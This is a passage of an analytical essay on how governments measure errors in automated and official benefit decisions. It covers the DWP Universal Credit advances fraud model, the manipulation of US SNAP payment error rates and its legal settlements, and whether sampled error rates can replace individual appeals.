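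All of this assumes officials were right when they refused a request. They could not see the model's score, but they could presumably see the claimant's age and nationality. If an official refused an honest request because a foreign document was hard to verify, DWP would have counted the referral as correct, and the 0.97 would be too high. An independent reviewer could test this by deciding a sample of the refusals again, but DWP has not published such a test.

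### What "2.9 times more effective" means

DWP's main evidence that the model works is that it identifies fraudulent advances 2.9 times as effectively as a random sample. Ministers and officials usually round this to three, as in a 2025 answer to an MP reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The figure compares the share of high-risk requests that officials refuse with the share they refuse in the control sample. Officials don't know which group a request belongs to, so their expectations should not have distorted the result much.

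The description of the control sample is confusing, though. In its fairness assessment, DWP said it combined a random sample of low-risk requests "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. If that meant half of each, the model could not have scored 2.9. Suppose officials refused 20% of high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones, the best possible result for the model. A sample split evenly would have a refusal rate of 10%, and 20% divided by 10% is 2. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would lower the ratio further.

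DWP probably meant that it sampled the same fraction of each group, for example 1% of high-risk requests and 1% of low-risk ones. The control sample would then have the same mix as all the requests the model scored, and a ratio of 2.9 would be possible. DWP should have said which design it used, because the two measure different things. It also gave no margin of error for the ratio and did not state how many files it was based on.

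Even if the 2.9 is exact, it measures only how well the model selects requests to refer, not how much fraud it misses. If the sample is representative of all requests, the share of all refusable requests that the model finds is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. A model that referred 1% of requests would find 2.9% of the refusable ones, and one that referred 20% would find 58%. DWP withheld the scale of the model's use from its transparency record, under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention of crime, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it finds.

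The 2.9 allows a rough estimate of the missing p. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, which is at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it paid. If officials refused 7.5% of a representative sample of requests, they would refuse about 22% of high-risk ones (2.9 × 7.5%). On that basis, officials went on to approve at least three quarters of the requests the model referred. The estimate is shaky because it treats a share of money as a share of requests and assumes that officials can spot fraud from the file. Still, it suggests that the columns for 10% and 20% in the table above are more realistic than the one for 50%.

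### How much fraud the model stops

DWP's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, gave the first public figures for the model's savings in December 2025, after appearing on 4 December before the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending. At the hearing, he said that DWP had applied machine learning to advances "in albeit quite a limited way" (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). His colleague Neil Couling put fraud on advances at "anything from zero to £60 million". When the MP Rupert Lowe objected that it could not be zero, Couling replied that it might be as low as £5 million.

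In a follow-up letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the permanent secretary, Schofield (2025), wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that officials then rejected. That is at most about £1.7 million a year, less than 3% of the £60 million at the top of DWP's estimate for a year's fraud on advances. If officials rejected 22% of the requests the model referred throughout the three years, they also approved about 25,000 of them. If they rejected 10%, they approved about 63,000.

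Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more. That is plausible, since identity checks and the prospect of scrutiny may deter people from trying, but it does not show how much the model itself prevented. DWP had said in the fairness assessment five months earlier that the model "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of the problem, but not how large that contribution was.

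Schofield also told the committee in the letter that DWP had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the proportion of advance requests that are fraudulent, and that it inferred the level from its wider fraud statistics. Yet DWP must know what share of its control sample officials refused, because it divided by that share to get 2.9. If the sample mirrors all requests, that share is a direct estimate of the figure the committee wanted. The sample may be too small, or a check before payment may catch too little of the fraud, but either problem would also make the 2.9 doubtful.

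### The department's defence and its critics

DWP concluded in July 2025 that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment, and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. It said the alternatives were to do nothing about fraud or to ask everyone for evidence, which would slow payments to all honest claimants. It relied mainly on having an official make each decision. It reported that when officials approved a request the model had referred, the median delay was one day, the same as under its other fraud controls.

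The one-day median is only partly reassuring because it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Up to half of these claimants could have waited longer than a day for money they needed for food or rent. DWP also measured the delay only for requests that officials approved. The figure therefore excludes the extra days claimants waited when an official declined an honest request and they had to apply again or appeal.

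DWP also suggested that the disparities arise because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. If a criminal invents a foreign claimant, referrals of non-UK nationals rise even though no real foreign claimant has done anything wrong. This could explain some of the difference in referrals. It is less convincing for the older groups, because invented claimants should lead to more refusals, but officials upheld fewer referrals of older people. The explanation would work for these groups only if officials were failing to detect many of the invented claimants.

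Critics think the model's benefits are too small to justify its effects. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project said the savings raised questions about whether the model was proportionate (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP did not tell Trendall's publication whether the model had saved more than it cost. Schofield had told the committee that fraud measures were meant to return £3 for every £1 spent. At that rate, savings of less than £5.0 million would justify spending less than £1.7 million over the three years.

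Amnesty International criticised the missing data on race and gender. In evidence to the committee, quoted by Trendall, it said DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using this limitation to excuse itself from its legal duty. "Untestable" is a little strong, because DWP could again ask a random sample of the people who skipped the equality questions to answer them, or publish the worst and best cases consistent with the answers it already has.

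### What DWP did about the findings

In February 2024, an internal DWP analysis found statistically significant disparities between groups, well before the department published any evidence of a problem. DWP's annual report that July discussed its use of machine learning and its safeguards in general terms. The report gave very little information about DWP's assessment of possible discrimination, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

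In August, the Public Law Project (2024) sent DWP a formal letter threatening legal action on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity that had supported people applying for advances. The Public Law Project argued that DWP's use of automation to triage these applications was unlawful. It also obtained the February analysis under freedom of information law, and the analysis became public in December 2024 with details of the affected groups blacked out.

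The assessment that DWP published on 17 July 2025 was therefore considerably more open. It named the groups and gave the size of the disparities, and DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about it the next day. But it covered requests made from April 2024 to March 2025, all after the internal analysis, so the finding of February 2024 had not prevented large disparities in the following financial year.

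In the July assessment, DWP promised to retrain the model, which means fitting it again to data on past requests, and then repeat the analysis to see whether the disparities by age and nationality had shrunk. It described retraining as part of normal maintenance and set no date for either step. Retraining carries risks, particularly if the past decisions it relies on were skewed.

By December, DWP had stated in its transparency record that it retrains the model if performance falls significantly "or if a fairness assessment identifies statistical disparities". Under that rule, the July results required retraining. But the rule sets no deadline and does not require DWP to suspend the model or raise the threshold for referrals in the meantime. It also doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be, so read literally, it would require retraining after almost any assessment. DWP did not report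 in the record that it had retrained the model, and it withheld information in 17 fields, including those on the training data and how DWP had cleaned it.

In April 2026, Trendall reported that DWP expected to publish details of the retraining that year in an "effectiveness assessment". The permanent secretary wrote to the committee on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the letter on 3 September. The listing for DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gives its subject as the model's effectiveness assessment, but does not show whether DWP had retrained the model by then. A higher effectiveness score would not show that the model was fair, because a retrained model could score 3.5 instead of 2.9 and still refer non-UK nationals twice as often.

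The promise to measure a second time is the more important one, but DWP does not appear to have published that measurement by early December 2026, nearly 17 months after making the promise. At the 2024-25 rate, DWP would have paid about two million more advances in that time. It may have retrained the model and found that the gaps had narrowed, but nobody outside the department can tell without a second set of the same ratios.

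One public body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), did examine the matter. It protects the rights that citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries kept in the United Kingdom after Brexit. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records its decision in August 2026 to take no further action. The IMA had visited DWP and seen classified information, which assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It concluded that DWP had effective safeguards and that the citizens it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

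The IMA saw evidence that the public has not, so its decision deserves some weight, but the reason it gave is weak. A model can refer one nationality more often without using nationality, because other details of a claim, such as how long someone has had a British bank account, may be more common among foreigners. DWP's own figure of 2.27 measures the result, regardless of what went into the score. The two findings could both be right if EU citizens have a much lower referral rate than other non-UK nationals, or if the IMA did not regard a referral and a day's delay as a disadvantage. The IMA's published summary gives no rates, so readers cannot judge.

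In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion had been upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The government replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer appears to rest on a distinction between investigating a claim for fraud and having an official review a request for an advance. It may be accurate, but the government provided none of the figures Spencer requested and did not update the results for the age groups that DWP had measured the year before.

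DWP is extending the approach. In November 2026 it was testing an AI model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), and it again said that staff would make all the decisions. Staff also made all the decisions on advances, but the model still sent them a disproportionate number of requests from older and foreign claimants.

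## What happens when an error rate carries money or reputation?

DWP's findings about its advances model carried no automatic penalty. In the United States, the error rate of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, could soon cost some state governments hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Typically a caseworker enters a household's income and rent, and eligibility software calculates the benefit. The rate counts errors by caseworkers, software and households together, so it is poor evidence of how accurate automated decisions are. But it shows what can happen to an error rate when money depends on it.

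SNAP paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in fiscal year 2025, according to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026). States decide who gets benefits, and until now the federal government has paid their full cost.

### How SNAP checks its decisions

Each month, every state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP. Its quality control reviewers recheck each household's circumstances and work out what the benefit should have been. In 2023, states reviewed 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, according to *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, then reviews about a third of those cases itself.

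USDA uses a regression to adjust the state's figure. In simplified form:

adjusted rate = federal rate on the subsample + slope × (state's rate on the full sample − state's rate on the subsample)

The estimated regression slope is close to 1 if state and federal findings rise and fall together. Suppose a state finds a 6% error rate in its full sample. In the cases USDA reviews again, the state found 5% and federal reviewers find 7%. With a slope of 1, the adjusted rate is 8%, which is the state's 6% plus the 2-point difference. A state that understates its errors throughout the sample gains nothing on average, because the federal finding replaces its own. This adjustment works only if the federal reviewers reach their findings independently.

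### What counts as an error

SNAP's payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. In fiscal 2026, errors of $58 or less do not count if the household is eligible. If a household is ineligible, its whole benefit counts as an error.

The national error rate for 2025 was made up of 9.28% overpayments and 1.33% underpayments, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* by CBPP, a think tank that opposes the new charges on states. Many of these errors are honest mistakes, and USDA (2025) stated that the rate does not measure fraud. The Trump administration has nevertheless described the errors as fraud, waste and abuse, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026).

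The payment error rate does not count eligible people whom a state wrongly refuses. States review refusals, suspensions and terminations separately to produce a "case and procedural error rate", which was 43.81% in 2024 according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group. This rate includes procedural faults in cases where the refusal itself was right, so FRAC goes too far in treating it as the share of people wrongly denied or cut off. It also leaves out applicants who could not get through to a caseworker for the compulsory interview, because they count as properly refused. The figure therefore cannot show how many eligible people went without help.

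### How states lowered their rates

USDA used to pay bonuses to states with low or improving SNAP payment error rates. Between 2004 and 2015, it paid more than $220 million in bonuses and imposed almost $27 million in penalties. Low rates also reflected well on USDA itself, which reported a national rate of 3.2% for 2013, the lowest in the program's history.

In September 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported on eight states. In all eight, auditors found consultants or review committees working to reduce the errors that reviewers had found, instead of improving the original decisions. A state SNAP director told the auditors that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

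One method was to look for an offsetting mistake. In one case, a reviewer found an overpayment of $164. On a consultant's advice, the state averaged the household's child support income over a longer period than usual and asked about child-care costs the household had never reported. Higher costs justify a higher benefit, so the recorded error fell to $84. In another case, a reviewer used extra pay slips to reduce an error from $91 to $74.

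Reviewers took each step only after finding an error, though it might have passed for thoroughness if they had taken it in every case. As a result, they removed errors that had been wrongly recorded but didn't catch the ones they had missed. One state sent 53 error cases to its committee in 2012 and reduced or removed the errors in 16. Its reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%, although the households had already received their benefits.

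In seven of the states, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes, and the auditors replied that they had found no evidence that training or better software explained the falls. But a state is more likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year, and its rate would probably fall the next year anyway, so the case notes are stronger evidence of manipulation than the 55% average fall.

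Federal reviewers should have caught this, but when USDA Office of Inspector General auditors examined 60 cases that federal reviewers had checked, they found that none had received a full, independent review. The reviewers had relied on partial files supplied by the states, and the states' results in 27 of the 60 cases were unsupported, questionable or inaccurate. In the earlier example, if federal reviewers had agreed with the state's 5%, the adjusted rate would have been 6% instead of 8%.

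The auditors also criticised USDA's handbook, under which reviewers in some cases had to calculate an error in two ways and report the smaller amount. The auditors considered this contrary to the regulations, but USDA said they had misunderstood its policy. The reviews also did not reliably lead to corrected payments for the households in the sample. In at least 13 of 45 cases, the household went on receiving the wrong amount after a reviewer had found information that should have changed it. One received $278 a month too much for eight months.

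### The missing rate and the settlements

USDA then checked every state's system. It found biased practices in 42 of the 53 state and territorial agencies, according to documents obtained by Agri-Pulse, a farming news service. According to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, the department could not calculate a national rate for 2015. It published rates for only the other 11 agencies. The fall in errors that USDA had celebrated two years earlier could no longer be verified.

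Virginia's social services department admitted that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers told their supervisors that the methods lacked integrity, and the department admitted that a manager had pressured and intimidated reviewers into using them. It paid $7.15 million, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*.

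According to the Justice Department, Wisconsin paid nearly $7 million after receiving bonuses for 2009 to 2011 that it was not entitled to. Texas, Alaska and Louisiana also settled. Mississippi's $5 million brought the total to $41 million, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020). The firm's *Catch of the Week* reports that Florida later paid $17.5 million and gave up $14.7 million in unpaid bonuses. The consultant and her company agreed to pay $751,571 to resolve allegations that they had caused states to submit false data, though such a settlement is not a finding of liability (Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*).

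The reforms addressed both the reviews and the bonuses. USDA's *SNAP QC Update* describes plans to assign corrected error rates to some states and give federal reviewers other data for verifying incomes. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. But states still conduct the first review, as they did before the scandal.

The national rate, once 3.2%, was 10.93% for 2024 and 10.62% for 2025. More honest measurement probably accounts for some of the rise, but the old figures are too unreliable to show how much.

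### What the 2025 law charges

A budget law of July 2025 made each state's share of SNAP benefits depend on its payment error rate. USDA (2026) published the 10.62% figure on 24 June, and the 2025 rates are the first that could determine a state's bill. Arizona, for example, paid out about $1.95 billion in benefits that year and had an error rate of 10.80%. By Corinth's figures, its annual bill at each level would be:

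| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Arizona's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | Nothing |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $98 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $195 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $293 million |

Arizona would owe $195 million at an error rate of 9.9% and $293 million at 10.1%. That difference in rates is about $3.9 million in payment errors a year, so each extra dollar of error would cost the state about $25. States review about 860 households on average, and if a typical household gets $350 a month, 0.2 percentage points is about $600 of errors in the sample. A reviewer's verdict on two households could therefore decide whether Arizona owes the extra $98 million, before any federal adjustment.

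The brackets are also narrow compared with the margin of error. Bauer and Schanzenbach put the average standard error of a state's rate at about 1.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide, while each middle bracket is only two points wide. A state with a true rate of 7%, the middle of its bracket, would have about an 18% chance of measuring below 6% and paying nothing, and the same chance of measuring 8% or more and paying at least double. Nebraska scored 5.9% for 2025 and credited its staff's diligence (Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*). The staff may deserve that credit, but a state with a true rate of 6.5% and a typical standard error would measure below 6% about a third of the time.

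USDA's older penalties, which remain in force, allow for chance variation by applying only if the lower end of the range for a state's error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate two years running. Corinth found that states' 2024 rates accounted for 76% of the variation in their 2025 rates, so Bauer and Schanzenbach go too far in arguing that a state's rate in one year has little predictive power for the next. Chance still matters a great deal to a state near a threshold, though it does not erase the difference between well-run and badly run states.

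For the first two years, the law also exempts states with error rates above 13.33% from paying a share of SNAP benefits. Alaska, at over 23%, qualifies for this delay, as do Oregon, Georgia and four other jurisdictions, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). A state at 13% could therefore owe 15% of its benefits while one at 14% owes nothing. Making errors on purpose would be illegal, but a state just above the threshold has little financial reason to lower its error rate before the exemption ends.

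The charges are due to start in October 2027. *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that leaders of the agriculture committees in Congress unveiled a farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would postpone the charges until fiscal 2030. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

### Fixing the causes, or refusing more people

Supporters of the law expect states to correct the causes of their errors once errors cost them money. AEI, a conservative think tank where Corinth works, argues that much of the total consists of correctable mistakes by claimants and officials. Arizona already has a specialist team that checks some cases before the decision is final. USDR, a non-profit that helps governments with technology, compared this team's data with quality control results. Its *Double check cases before final determination* reports that extra criteria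 for choosing which cases to check could catch almost two thirds of errors, though applicants may wait longer.

Other improvements will take time and money. Many states use decades-old computer systems, and some want AI tools to catch errors, but new software needs federal permission and staff need training (Marketplace, *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors*, 2026). The same 2025 law cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, starting in October 2026.

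Critics expect states to demand more paperwork and turn more people away, and Corinth shows when this would lower the error rate. Adding a household lowers a state's rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. In a state at 10%, a pensioner on a fixed income with an expected error of 2% would bring the rate down. A family with irregular shifts and an expected error of 20% would push it up, even if the family was entitled to SNAP. The state can lower its rate by enrolling the pensioner, but also by asking the family for so many documents that it gives up. The formula doesn't necessarily reward a smaller caseload, but it penalises a state for helping people whose incomes are hard to verify.

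CBPP's *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* counted roughly 100 bills in 35 states responding to the law's SNAP changes. Bills in nine states would add paperwork by requiring citizens to document their citizenship, and several have passed. Code for America's *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) warns that some policy options open to states are likely to increase errors.

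The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona. The 2025 law also widened work requirements and ended some refugees' eligibility, so the fall alone does not show that states were trying to keep their error rates down. Corinth compared states by how strong their incentive was to lower error rates. Caseloads fell by an average of 10.3% where the incentive was strongest, or 9.0% without Arizona. They fell by 7.0% in states with error rates below 6% and by 7.2% in those above 13.33%, and Corinth found no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against a simple link between incentives and caseloads. The comparison cannot detect a response that all states shared, and it does not show whether the people who left SNAP were eligible.

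There is even less evidence on whether states are fixing causes. The National Governors Association's *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data* (2026) notes that the 2025 rates cover a period before states began their coordinated efforts. The 2026 rates should come out around June 2027. If they are lower, it will matter whether wrongful refusals have risen.

### Moving the rate without changing a decision

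A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Whoever defines an error, draws the sample or scores the cases can change the error rate without changing any decision. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, for instance, reported an inflated accuracy rate.

USDA changed the definition of an error in 2012 by raising the tolerance from $25 to $50, so a $40 overpayment to an eligible household no longer counted. Corinth identified a less obvious flaw in how the rate is calculated. The formula divides errors by benefits paid, and an overpayment increases both. If the state's rate is R, an overpayment of e dollars raises it in proportion to e × (1 − R), while an equal underpayment raises it in proportion to e × (1 + R). At a rate of 10%, underpaying a household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. Overpaying an eligible household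 by $58 lowers the rate, because the extra money counts as a benefit but not as an error.

Dividing errors by what households should have received would remove this advantage and raise states' rates, according to AEI's *How Fixing SNAP’s Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026). The national rate would rise from 10.62% to about 11.5%, ignoring errors below the tolerance.

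Dropping cases can have a larger effect. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 households receiving $300 each, and 100 of them have errors averaging $240. The error rate is 8%. If reviewers find excuses to drop 28 of those 100, the rate falls to 5.9%, and a state the size of Arizona would save $195 million a year. USDA now assigns estimated errors to incomplete cases, which should reduce the gain from dropping cases.

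An agency that monitors its own software often decides what counts as an error, chooses the sample and does the scoring, without outside review. It may face less financial pressure than an American state, but a minister who has promised that a system works has a reason to prefer a low error rate.

### Which safeguards would help

Independent re-review is the best protection against biased scoring, if reviewers see the full file and gather their own evidence. A National Academy panel recommended in 1987 that federal reviewers do all the quality control, and the USDA Office of Inspector General asked USDA to reconsider the idea in 2015. USDA cited a 1989 study that found no strong evidence that error rates would differ and put the extra federal cost at 16%, but that study predated the consultants. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the whole system now costs about $100 million a year, so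 even a 16% increase would be far less than Arizona could owe for crossing one threshold. Federal reviewers would still need protection from their own department, which also wants to report falling error rates.

Published definitions and data let outsiders test the formula. Corinth could find the formula's bias towards overpayment, and the Better Government Lab's *SNAP PER Cost Share Projection* could use public case data to estimate what states would owe if Congress removed the tolerance. But publishing them would not have revealed that Virginia was dropping inconvenient cases, because the problem lay in how reviewers handled the files.

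Neither safeguard removes the reward for turning eligible people away. To remove it, wrongful refusals have to count equally with payment errors. Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits with $80 million of errors, a rate of 8%, and wrongly refuses people a further $40 million. If it then drives away eligible families who would have received $20 million, with $4 million of errors, its payment error rate falls to 7.8% and its share of the cost falls from 10% to 5%. If wrongly refused benefits counted as both errors and benefits due, its rate would rise from 11.5% to 13.1%.

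SNAP's present procedural error rate could not serve this purpose, because it counts both wrong outcomes and faulty paperwork. States would need to work out what each wrongly refused household should have received. Federal reviewers would also need to check a sample of those refusals, since states would have the same reason to understate them.

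## Can a good error rate take the place of individual review?

Suppose an agency's software makes a million decisions a year and independent reviewers, using a properly drawn sample, find 2% of them wrong. That is 20,000 people. If 5% of those people appeal and half of them win, tribunals correct 500 decisions and the other 19,500 stand. Sampling leads to no corrections among the 20,000 unless the agency traces similar cases and decides them again. Whether the agency could do without appeals depends on their purpose, which lawyers have argued about since the 1970s.

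### Why better management might protect more people

An appeal rate as low as 5% is realistic. Between October 2013 and December 2015, British claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a sickness benefit, had 974,230 assessments of their ability to work. Tribunals completed 28,580 appeals, just under 3% of that number, according to Thomas and Tomlinson's *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*. Officials made those decisions, and some claimants got what they wanted and had no reason to appeal. The appeal rate among people who were wrongly refused is unknown.

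With so few appeals, a tiny improvement in the original decisions would do as much good as the whole appeal system. If the agency in the example cut its error rate from 2% to 1.95%, 500 people would escape an error, as many as tribunals now put right. They would include people who would never have appealed, and none of them would wait months for a hearing. (The agency would struggle to prove that it had done this, because confirming so small a fall from random samples would take hundreds of thousands of files a year.)

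The argument is stronger for software than for officials. Citron observed that automated systems combine decisions about individuals with rulemaking. Suppose one misread rule causes 8,000 of the 20,000 errors. About 400 of the people affected appeal and 200 win, but each win replaces only one decision, and the judges may not know about each other's cases. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would include about eight of these errors. Reviewers in a single office could notice the repetition, and correcting the code would prevent about 8,000 errors the next year.

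### What the US Supreme Court decided in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American constitutional law gives this reasoning some support. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it refused to extend that requirement to disability benefits. Officials had decided from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could answer in writing before his payments stopped and have a full hearing afterwards, and he would receive the missed payments if he won.

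The Court weighed the claimant's interest in the payments against the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure. It also considered the risk of a wrong decision and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. It judged the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and warned that spending money on procedure might leave less for deserving claimants.

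A social security appeal in Britain cost £592 in 2015, so £1 million would have paid for about 1,690 more appeals and, if half succeeded, corrected about 845 decisions. In the example, it would be better to spend the £1 million on reviewers and programmers instead if they could cut the error rate by more than 0.085 percentage points. That is doubtful, since the random reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals produced no measurable improvement.

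*Mathews* concerned when a hearing should take place, though, not whether to hold one. The Court relied on Eldridge's right to a hearing, and then to judicial review, before the decision against him became final. An agency that offered a good error rate in place of any hearing would go well beyond what the Court approved. Even delaying a hearing can do real harm. The wait for a final decision exceeded a year, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the couple and their children were sleeping in one bed.

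The judges also had no sound estimate of the risk they were weighing. The parties put the rate at which officials' decisions were reversed between 3.3% and 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The same problem arises in the example, where tribunals overturn 50% of appeals and 0.05% of all decisions, but the true error rate is 2%. A random sample of decisions would have given the Court a better estimate.

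*System Errors and Due Process*, a 2025 post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, raises a similar problem with *Herring v. United States* (2009). Police had arrested a man on a warrant that was still in a local database months after it had been withdrawn. The Supreme Court let his conviction stand, partly because the mistake was not "systematic error", but the justices could hardly have known whether it was without a check of the database. An error rate would have been useful evidence in his case, which is different from using it in place of a hearing.

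### What the claimant would lose

A woman among the 20,000 who were wrongly refused has an even chance of getting a correct decision if she appeals, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in a random sample of 1,000. If the error rate falls to 1% next year, that will not reverse her refusal this year.

She would also lose the chance to explain herself to someone who could change the decision. Mashaw, who had made the original case for management, wrote in 1976 that the *Mathews* test "conceives of the values of procedure too narrowly" because it concentrated on accuracy. Marcus and colleagues want much more monitoring in American civil courts, but they too conclude that even an excellent quality programme cannot give a person the dignity of being heard. If they are right, even people whom the software correctly refuses are owed a hearing, so an error rate of zero would not remove the need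 for one.

*Goldberg* is an awkward precedent for this view. Brennan wrote in the opinion that a hearing before termination served "one function only", preventing wrongful terminations, though he later insisted that the decision was also about dignity. The view also does little for the 95% of wronged claimants who never appeal, since they never have the hearing that is meant to show them respect.

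The case for appeals is stronger where the rule itself is unlawful. Suppose the software misreads the statute in a further 50,000 cases and the reviewers rely on the same misreading. The agency will keep reporting an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 7%. At the same appeal rate, 2,500 of the people affected would go to a tribunal. One well-argued case could expose the fault, as legal challenges did with Australia's Robodebt.

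One person's objection can also force an agency to let outsiders examine its software. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, New York's medical examiner refused to disclose the code of a program that interpreted mixed DNA samples. After a defendant objected, a federal judge ordered disclosure, outside experts found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program.

Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* describes a Canadian case, *Barre*, in which two people lost their refugee status after a minister produced photographs that seemed to match them to Kenyan students. They objected that the match probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mainly because the decision-maker had not adequately explained the refusal to look into the objection.

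Finally, appeals give outsiders a rough check on an agency that measures its own error rate. If tribunals overturn 500 decisions, an agency that reports an error rate of 0.03%, or 300 errors, would need to explain the difference. The check is very rough, however, because the agency could report 1%, half the true rate, and the appeals would not contradict it.

### Britain's move from appeals to internal review

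British governments have mostly replaced appeals with internal review, not with sampling. Mandatory reconsideration of benefit decisions dates from 2013, and the Immigration Act 2014 removed many immigration appeals altogether. Ministers could point to large savings in time and money. The figures that Thomas and Tomlinson collected for social security, all for decisions by officials, also show a growing gap in results:

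| | Mandatory reconsideration | Tribunal appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per case, 2015 | £80 | £592 |
| Usual time, around 2016 | 9 days (sickness benefit) | 17 weeks |
| Claimants who succeeded, 2013 | 35% | 40% |
| Claimants who succeeded, 2017 | 17% | 65% |

The success rate on appeal rose by 25 percentage points. If reconsideration had been catching the plain mistakes, the cases left for tribunals should have been harder to win, so the rise suggests that it did this poorly. Other explanations are possible, because claimants can bring new evidence to a tribunal, and having to challenge a decision twice may discourage everyone except those with the strongest cases.

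Internal review reaches more people than appeals do. The department registered 128,790 reconsiderations in the period when tribunals completed 28,580 sickness benefit appeals. At the average success rates for social security, 20% for reconsiderations and 53% for appeals, about 26,000 decisions would have changed after reconsideration and 15,000 after appeal. This estimate is rough because the averages cover several benefits. But a quick, mediocre review may correct more decisions than a thorough one if many more people use it.

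The immigration changes are harder to defend, because they left many people unable to appeal to a tribunal afterwards. Tribunals were allowing over 45% of immigration appeals, whereas only 18% of administrative reviews succeeded. The two groups of cases were different, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' mistakes. But an official inspector found that the reviews were being conducted by junior, untrained staff, who had wrongly rejected valid applications and missed some casework errors. Checks on the quality of the reviews were minimal and ineffectual.

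Sampling was also too limited to fill the gap in social security. Experienced colleagues checked only "a couple" of each benefit official's decisions a year. An official who got 10% of decisions wrong would have an 81% chance of passing two random checks. Pooling results across thousands of officials could give a decent estimate of the department's error rate, but it would reveal little about which officials needed training.

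### Challenging the whole system in court

A lawsuit can challenge the system that produced a decision. In *Q&A*, the barrister Amunwa (2025) gives a working definition of a systemic challenge as a claim that targets the underlying lawfulness of a decision-making system affecting a class of people. If such a claim succeeds, it might help many of the 19,500 people who did not appeal.

For a time, English courts used tests that seemed suited to statistical evidence. In a 2020 case, the High Court asked whether a policy created a real risk of unfairness in a significant number of cases (Goudie, 2020, *Systemic Unfairness*). The following April, the Court of Appeal held that a public body could not answer a claim of systemic unfairness by saying that each person could seek judicial review. Goudie (2021), in a second note with the same title, stressed that the threshold was still high. The unfairness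 had to be inherent in the system, and some aberrant decisions would not be enough.

The Supreme Court adopted a narrower test for written policies in July 2021, in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. A convicted sex offender had challenged guidance on when police should tell members of the public about such convictions, arguing that it should say more clearly when officers must hear from the offender first. The Court rejected the claim because the question was whether the policy authorised or approved unlawful conduct. A judge answers that by comparing the policy with the law, so guidance that states the law correctly could pass even if officials misapplied it in a fifth of cases. The Court also said that anyone treated unfairly is entitled to redress, whether or not a policy was the cause. The judgment therefore makes individual review more important, since a high error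 rate alone will not make a policy unlawful.

The guidance in that case was written for police officers, and how it applies to software is uncertain. A fixed rule in code that contradicts the statute ought to fail the test, because the program will break the law every time it applies the rule. A risk model has no such written rule to check against the statute. Its faults appear in error rates and differences between groups, a kind of evidence the test hardly allows.

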